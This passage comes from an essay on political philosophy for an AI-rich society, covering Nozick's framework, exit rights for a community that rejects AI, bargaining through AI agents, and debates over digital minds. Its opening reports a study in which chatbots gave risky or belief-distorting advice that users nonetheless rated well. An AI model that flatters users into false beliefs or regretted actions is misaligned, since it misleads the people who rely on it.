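People rated conversations that carried these risks more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when people had apparently come to believe something false, but below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard Anthropic system that scores possible replies during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor reliably discouraged risky ones.

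The study covers one company's chatbot, and newer models may behave differently. It also can't show what people would have done without AI. A shy person who asks for help with a message to someone he likes may be doing what he wants. But the graders saw only single conversations, and few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong, so the study probably missed some of the harm.

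### Protecting choice without taking it over

Paternalism means interfering with adults' choices for their own good. If a government gave people a basic income so they could live as they liked, telling them how to live would defeat the purpose. Rules for companies are easier to defend than rules for users. If the law stopped chatbots from taking secret commissions, Denise could still choose any course, and she would have better information.

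Warning labels would restrict people even less, but they probably don't work. Studies have not found that labeling a message as written by AI makes it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI systems depends mainly on those who build and deploy them. But someone would have to check that accuracy, and a government with the power to decide what chatbots may say about politics could use it to manipulate voters. A rule about hidden payments is safer because officials don't have to decide which opinions are true.

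Companies could also design assistants that help people work out what they value before offering a verdict. Sharma and colleagues favour this approach, but it can be paternalistic too. An adult who asks whether to leave her husband may want a straight answer, and people often defer to doctors and friends for good reasons. Letting users choose how the assistant responds would respect both those who want an answer and those who want help deciding. Denise might choose direct answers about tools, but prefer the assistant to ask her questions about her marriage.

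Gamblers could set their own spending limits, with cuts taking effect at once and increases only after a week. This is hardly paternalistic, because it holds people to a decision they made with a clear head. But these limits don't help someone who never wants to stop. To help that person, the government would have to tax or ban gambling. Raz's theory gives some support to a tax, because he thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile, though he opposed using the criminal law to stop conduct that harms nobody.

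*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds Raz's claim about worthwhile choices too strong, and Wall argues that some people need bad options to have an adequate range of choices. Sobriety, for instance, may mean more to someone who could easily have bought a drink. A ban is therefore easiest to justify when a product makes most of its money from people who are trying to quit.

People who have learned to want little need a chance to see what else they might do. Schools could take teenagers to workshops, farms and universities, and adults could try a course for a week before paying for it. If a man who can't use the stairs says he is happy at home, the city could still install a lift in his building, since he may change his mind once he can get out. Nobody would make him use it. Children are harder to help in this way if their parents or community control what they see.

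## Could people who live in very different ways share one society?

Denise wants to learn carpentry and live with her sister. Other people with $18,000 a year might pool their money to live as monks, as full-time gamers or as farmers who use no machine invented after 1900. Most of these people need others to share their way of life, and some also need their neighbours to stay away. A nudist village and a strict religious one can't both set the rules for the same beach. The best-known plan for how such people could live side by side is the "framework for utopia" in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

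### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick begins with an imaginary power:

1. You imagine any world you like, with any inhabitants, and go to live in it.
2. Everyone you have imagined has the same power and can leave for a world of their own.
3. If they go, you can stay in what is left of your world or imagine another, and the process repeats.
4. A world is stable once nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would rather live in.

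Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some of its people may not.

The power to leave limits what anyone can take from others. Suppose Paul imagines a kingdom where 99 subjects each earn $100 and pay him $40. They can all imagine the same kingdom without Paul, so they leave and keep the $40. If Paul is a doctor whose presence is worth $10 to each of them, they will each pay him up to $10 to have him there. In a stable world, nobody takes more from the others than they gain from his company. Because people want different things, many different worlds can be stable, and no single one is a utopia for everyone.

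Nozick recognised that real life differs from this model. People can't create their ideal neighbours, communities quarrel with each other, moving costs money, and some communities hide the alternatives from their members. He thought the closest real equivalent is a society of many voluntary communities. Anyone may found one, recruit members or leave, but nobody may force others to join. Each community can be as strict as its members accept. It may ban alcohol, share all property or require prayer at dawn, though the state could not impose any of these on everyone. Nozick remarked that the framework is libertarian, but that perhaps none of the communities within it would be.

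Nozick had a practical reason for not choosing the best kind of community and building it for everyone. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that people and their relationships are so complex that even if one ideal pattern existed, planners would be very unlikely to find it. Nozick relied instead on trial and error, in which people try out many communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones.

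Trial and error selects for communities that attract and keep members, but those communities are not necessarily good for their members. A community can keep people by making them happy or by making them afraid of the outside world. Nozick's argument is therefore weaker when people are less able to leave.

### Who would pay for people to leave?

The state Nozick defended protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. He compared taxing wages to forced labour, so he would have rejected a basic income funded by such a tax. His objection also applies to taxes on machines that their owners acquired fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held in his last book that a society may compel people only to respect each other's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked.

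A publicly funded framework therefore departs from the original, but in one respect it is closer to the thought experiment. Leaving an imagined world costs nothing, whereas leaving a real village takes money for a bus fare, a deposit on a flat and living expenses. People without that money may have to stay in what is, for them, an east-berlin. An exit right here means a person's secure ability to leave a community, including the means to live elsewhere. Nozick could reply that a right to leave doesn't oblige strangers to pay for the journey. Anyone who accepts that reply must also accept that many people would have a right to choose their community but little ability to use it.

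People who need a lot of care and have little to offer in return would also fare badly under the original framework. Communities would compete for Paul the doctor, but a man who needs round-the-clock nursing would depend on other people's kindness. A public income large enough to cover his extra costs would give every community some reason to admit him.

### Two archipelagos

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas proposed a looser arrangement in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures communities as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may associate with whomever they like and live according to their conscience, and nobody may stop them from leaving a community. The state keeps the peace between communities but does not try to make them just or unite them around shared values.

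Scott Alexander uses the same image in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Alexander adds a central government, UniGov, that does far more than Kukathas would allow.

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a community be strict inside? | Yes, if members consent | Yes, if nobody forces members to stay | Yes, within UniGov's rules |
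| What help do leavers get? | Protection from force | Protection from force | Free transport, and a capital that admits everyone |
| What about children? | They must somehow learn of the alternatives | Their families and communities decide | UniGov limits how parents may treat them and teaches every child about other islands |
| How do communities treat each other? | The state protects everyone's rights | They tolerate each other | An army stops wars and serious pollution, and islands may shut out foreign media |
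| What do taxes pay for? | Protection only | Keeping the peace | The army, schools and transport, with a possible charge on people who leave to avoid paying for services they have used |

Kukathas doesn't think people are unfree to leave just because they would lose a great deal by going. A woman who would lose her home and family faces a painful choice, but the choice is still hers. On Van Parijs's account, she has the formal freedom to leave but not the real freedom.

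Kukathas's better argument is that a state strong enough to correct every unjust community is also strong enough to impose its own mistakes on all of them. Canada and Australia took many thousands of Indigenous children from their families because officials thought they were protecting the children and giving them a better upbringing. Both governments later apologised.

Alexander gives individuals much more protection, but his islands are less independent than they look. UniGov has a teacher in every village and laws on how to bring up children, and it will use force against any island that tries to keep someone from leaving. The wizard also solves the land problem by magic, whereas in the real world somebody already owns the good land.

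### A community that rejects AI

Suppose 300 adults and 200 children live in a valley where their religion forbids all use of AI. They farm by hand, own everything in common and teach their children until age 14. Few of the adults have lived anywhere else. They accept harder work and worse medicine than they could have, and if that is what they want, a free society has no reason to stop them.

#### Leaving with something to live on

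Esther, who is 40, wants to leave. She has worked in the valley all her life and owns nothing. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada heard a similar case, *Hofer v. Hofer*. A colony of Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, had expelled members for joining another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets and got nothing, because they had agreed that the colony would own everything.

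An individual basic income would help Esther more than a claim on the farm, as long as she still received it after leaving. The law would have to stop her from signing away future payments, just as it might stop people from borrowing against them. She could still hand over each payment as it arrived, and the elders would expect her to. The valley's 300 adults together receive $5.4 million a year. If the government kept back a twentieth of each person's payment in an account that only that person could open, Esther would have $18,000 after twenty years, before interest. The valley would have $270,000 less to spend each year, a fairly small cost for giving every adult the means to leave.

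The elders might refuse money that machines had earned. The Amish, a real community of this kind in the United States, can opt out of Social Security taxes if they give up the benefits. If the elders could opt out for everyone, Esther's exit fund would disappear. The government could instead hold any payment a member refuses and let her claim it if she leaves.

#### Women and dissenters

Money removes only some of the obstacles to leaving. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in a 2002 article that the women with the most reason to leave strict communities often have the least realistic chance of doing so. Many have less schooling than their brothers, marry young and grow up learning that a good woman obeys. Esther might also have to leave her children behind. Okin concluded that a formal right to leave is therefore no excuse for ignoring how a group treats its women.

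The power to leave can help women who stay. If a community's elders know that any wife could leave and still have an income, they have more reason to listen to wives. But this works better for women whom the community would miss than for those it would be glad to lose. And a woman who believes that God wants her to obey may never think of threatening to leave.

Esther's brother Amos is losing his hearing and wants hearing aids that use AI, but he also wants to stay in the valley. If the law made the community accept the hearing aids, it would overrule a belief that holds the community together. If it did nothing, Amos would have to choose between hearing his grandchildren and living among them. A court could let the community exclude him from its ceremonies but stop it from evicting him without compensation. Kukathas would probably object even to that, because the community would no longer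 control its own membership.

#### Children

The 200 children in the valley did not choose to live there. The leading American case on how far parents may choose a way of life for their children is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish and Mennonite fathers refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a court fined each of them $5. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, reasoning that one or two more years of school would add little, that Amish teenagers learned useful work at home, and that high school threatened a religious way of life that had lasted for centuries.

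Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had mostly considered what the parents wanted. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and her whole life could depend on the decision. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later developed a similar idea, a child's "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices before she is old enough to make them.

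Basic income weakens one of the usual reasons for more schooling. Esther's daughter Ruth, who is 14, wouldn't need a diploma to eat if she left. But she would still have to understand the society she was joining. A teenager who had never used a chatbot might believe any answer it gave her. The state could require her to learn to read well, manage money and understand how AI works, all from a human teacher and without using a machine. It could also require something like Alexander's class, where she would learn about other communities and how to reach them.

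Nozick foresaw that parents in a community that shuns the outside world might object to their children hearing about it. No upbringing keeps every option open. A child who grows up with an AI tutor and every film ever made may find it impossible to join the valley later. The Amish baptise people only as adults, and most of their children do join, which suggests that a strict community can offer a choice and survive. But by then, their education has prepared them much better for staying than for leaving.

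Medicine could become the hardest question. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. If human doctors saved 85 percent of children with a certain cancer and AI saved 86 percent, a parent who insisted on a human doctor would be taking a small risk for a deep belief. If AI saved 99 percent, a judge would have good grounds to order the treatment, so the valley will find it harder to keep AI away from sick children as AI improves.

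#### Harm to outsiders

People outside the valley may object to choices made there that harm them. A 2014 measles outbreak in Ohio infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish, because too few had been vaccinated. A disease that stays in one community mainly harms that community's children, but it can also spread to visitors and to newborns elsewhere. The government could require vaccines, or require people to stay home during an outbreak, without forbidding anything else the community does.

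Outsiders could also spoil life in the valley without entering it. Delivery drones might fly overhead all day, or a robot farm upstream might take most of the river's water.

### Bargaining through AI agents

Séb Krier, the Google DeepMind policy researcher who criticised the *AI 2040* plan, suggests that AI could settle many such conflicts without new laws. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal themselves if bargaining were easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result takes too much time and money, so governments make one rule for all.

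Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that bargains for them based on what they care about. If a family has a child with asthma, its agent asks a high price for letting a diesel truck into the street, and the truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the agents drop the price to zero. Ten thousand poor residents could instantly form a coalition and demand compensation from a factory that today would ignore them.

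Even if negotiating costs nothing, the outcome can depend on who the law says must pay whom. Suppose a delivery company would gain $40,000 a year by flying over a valley. The community there has little cash and could pay at most $25,000 a year for quiet skies, but it wouldn't give up quiet for less than $100,000. Neither side can offer enough to change the other's mind, so whether the company flies depends on whether the law starts by giving it the right to fly or giving the community the right to quiet.

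Krier accepts this and calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let elected governments change them. He also points out that a poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs the money now. A basic income would make such sales less common, which is a good reason to combine the two ideas.

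His answer to people who hold out for absurd prices suits the valley less well. He would charge them a regular fee, set as a percentage of whatever price they name, to make bluffing expensive. But the fee would penalize deep attachment as much as bluffing. Suppose the valley's land has a market value of $2 million and the community sincerely wouldn't leave its ancestors' graves for less than $20 million. A 2 percent fee would come to $400,000 a year if the community named its honest price, compared with $40,000 if it named the market price.

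Krier would keep some decisions out of the market. Each person would have an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, regardless of wealth. That protects the poor from the rich, but a nearby city of 300,000 could still outvote a village of 300. The villagers also couldn't use AI agents to bargain for them without breaking their own rules, and a human lawyer couldn't keep up with prices that change by the second. People like them need some fixed rights that hold whether or not they bargain.

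On the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, a reader objected that the rich would have better agents that could outwit everyone else's. Krier expects agents, like phones, to become cheap and equally good for everyone, and suggests that governments provide a basic one to people who can't afford it, as they do with public defenders. This may not be enough, because although a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, he can buy far more computing power for his agent, and even a small advantage in planning could be worth a lot in a negotiation.

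Krier's state is small but essential. It enforces contracts, protects basic rights and bans things that no payment can make acceptable, such as engineered pandemics. It resembles Nozick's framework, except that it also provides publicly funded agents.

### Deciding what AGI is for

Drone routes and noise are easier to bargain over than the overall direction of society. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, thinks people need to discuss that direction directly. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and people must decide which changes they want from AGI. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century.

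Nozick's framework also supports humility. Stalin and Mao forced a single plan on whole countries, and millions of people died. But Cave starts with a decision that society makes together, whereas Nozick would let people sort themselves into communities. Each approach leaves something out. The valley can choose its own prayers and school, but it can't decide alone who owns the world's robots or whether armies use them. A society has to settle such questions together before its communities can go their own ways.

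It matters who leads that discussion. Cave's essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute's platform. Its managing editor is Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Cave works at a university, and according to the platform, its writers will not always agree. Still, a company trying to build AGI has an interest in how people imagine the result.

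### Could a rich and free society still go badly wrong?

Exit rights protect only those who can leave. Suppose an island in Alexander's archipelago runs factory farms, or owns a million digital minds that can suffer. Every human resident lives there by choice, but the pigs and the digital minds can't ask UniGov to help them leave. Nozick himself argued that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify what it does to animals. His framework can't settle such questions, because we have to decide who counts before we can use it to work out whose rights the state should protect.

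In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that a society could be rich, free and liked by everyone in it and still miss most of what it could have achieved. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. Most people would call this a wonderful future, and it is roughly what advocates of AI abundance hope for.

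MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could realistically reach. They count a future as less than half as good if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They conclude that most futures probably fall below half, including many that sound marvellous, though they admit this isn't intuitively obvious.

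#### One large mistake

As their first piece of evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the tens of billions of farm animals that live in misery every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Most people don't notice anything wrong, just as most people in slave-owning societies didn't. Greater wealth would not end factory farming by itself, although cheap meat grown without animals would help.

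Digital minds could be a larger version of the same problem. If people own them as they own software today, a vast number of them might live far worse than they need to. Giving them the vote has risks too. If they multiply faster than humans, they could soon control the government, and anyone who thinks human values matter in their own right might consider that a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know the right policy, but they argue that a contented society could choose the wrong one.

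They suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.8 on all of them has a value of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A society that scores 0.95 on four of the five factors and 0.1 on the fifth, the treatment of digital minds, has nearly the same average score, but its value is only 0.08. If all five scores are random and independent, the average value is about 0.03.

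#### Replies

That number is much lower than it might be because it assumes the five scores are independent. A society that took animal suffering seriously, for example, would probably also ask whether its digital minds could suffer. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 0.17, more than five times as high. That is still far from mostly great, so this objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

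*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can never give a negative number, even though a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. This criticism of the model is fair, but it makes the warning about animals and digital minds more urgent.

Measuring a future against the best possible one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, can also mislead. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* acknowledges that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be like the present world without its pain. Someone deciding whether to support a basic income can reasonably care more about whether people's lives would be good than about how far those lives would fall short of perfection.

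Much of the shortfall comes from scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a happy society spread across the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the assumption. They could say instead that value levels off, so that a hundred billion good lives is already close to the maximum.

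MacAskill and Moorhouse think this escape is harder than it looks. If good and bad things level off separately, even a tiny proportion of suffering in a huge civilisation can cancel out most of the good. If people first subtract the bad from the good and then level off the result, a future with a million galaxies of misery could still count as excellent, as long as it had slightly more than enough happiness elsewhere to make up for it. Both results are odd, but mainly for civilisations that span galaxies, and we can learn little from them about whether 300 villagers and a city can live well next to each other.

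Regardless of this arithmetic, anyone who thinks a being's suffering matters, no matter who owns that being, has a reason to limit what communities may do to those who can't leave. That includes animals and digital minds. People will disagree about which beings can be harmed, and that makes it harder for them to tolerate each other's ways of living. Opponents of abortion, for example, already think that free societies ignore the greatest wrong, and they would not accept a society where each community set its own rule on abortion.

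#### Trading with people who disagree

People may not have to agree completely to share a society. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers a future where only a minority cares about doing what is best, and that minority bargains with everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the population cares deeply about farm animals, and most others just want cheap sausages. The minority could pay farmers to switch to meat grown without animals, and both sides would be better off. Krier's agents would make such deals easier to arrange.

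The main danger of paying people to stop cruel practices is extortion. If campaigners will pay to close a cruel farm, someone could open one just to be paid to close it. An extortionist could create millions of digital minds as victims in an afternoon. A law against cruelty would remove the threat, but a minority could pass one only with support from people who don't yet share its view.

According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill says the strongest argument against his approach is that it is unclear how much anyone can do to steer society towards a much better future. He therefore favours "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can find its own way to something better, rather than choosing a final utopia now. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing a dictatorship after AGI among the ways to keep options open.

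Nozick's communities could help with this, since people learn from seeing others live differently. They work best when people can undo their mistakes. A village that bans music can bring it back next year, but an island that gave votes to a fast-growing population of digital minds might not be able to reverse that decision later.
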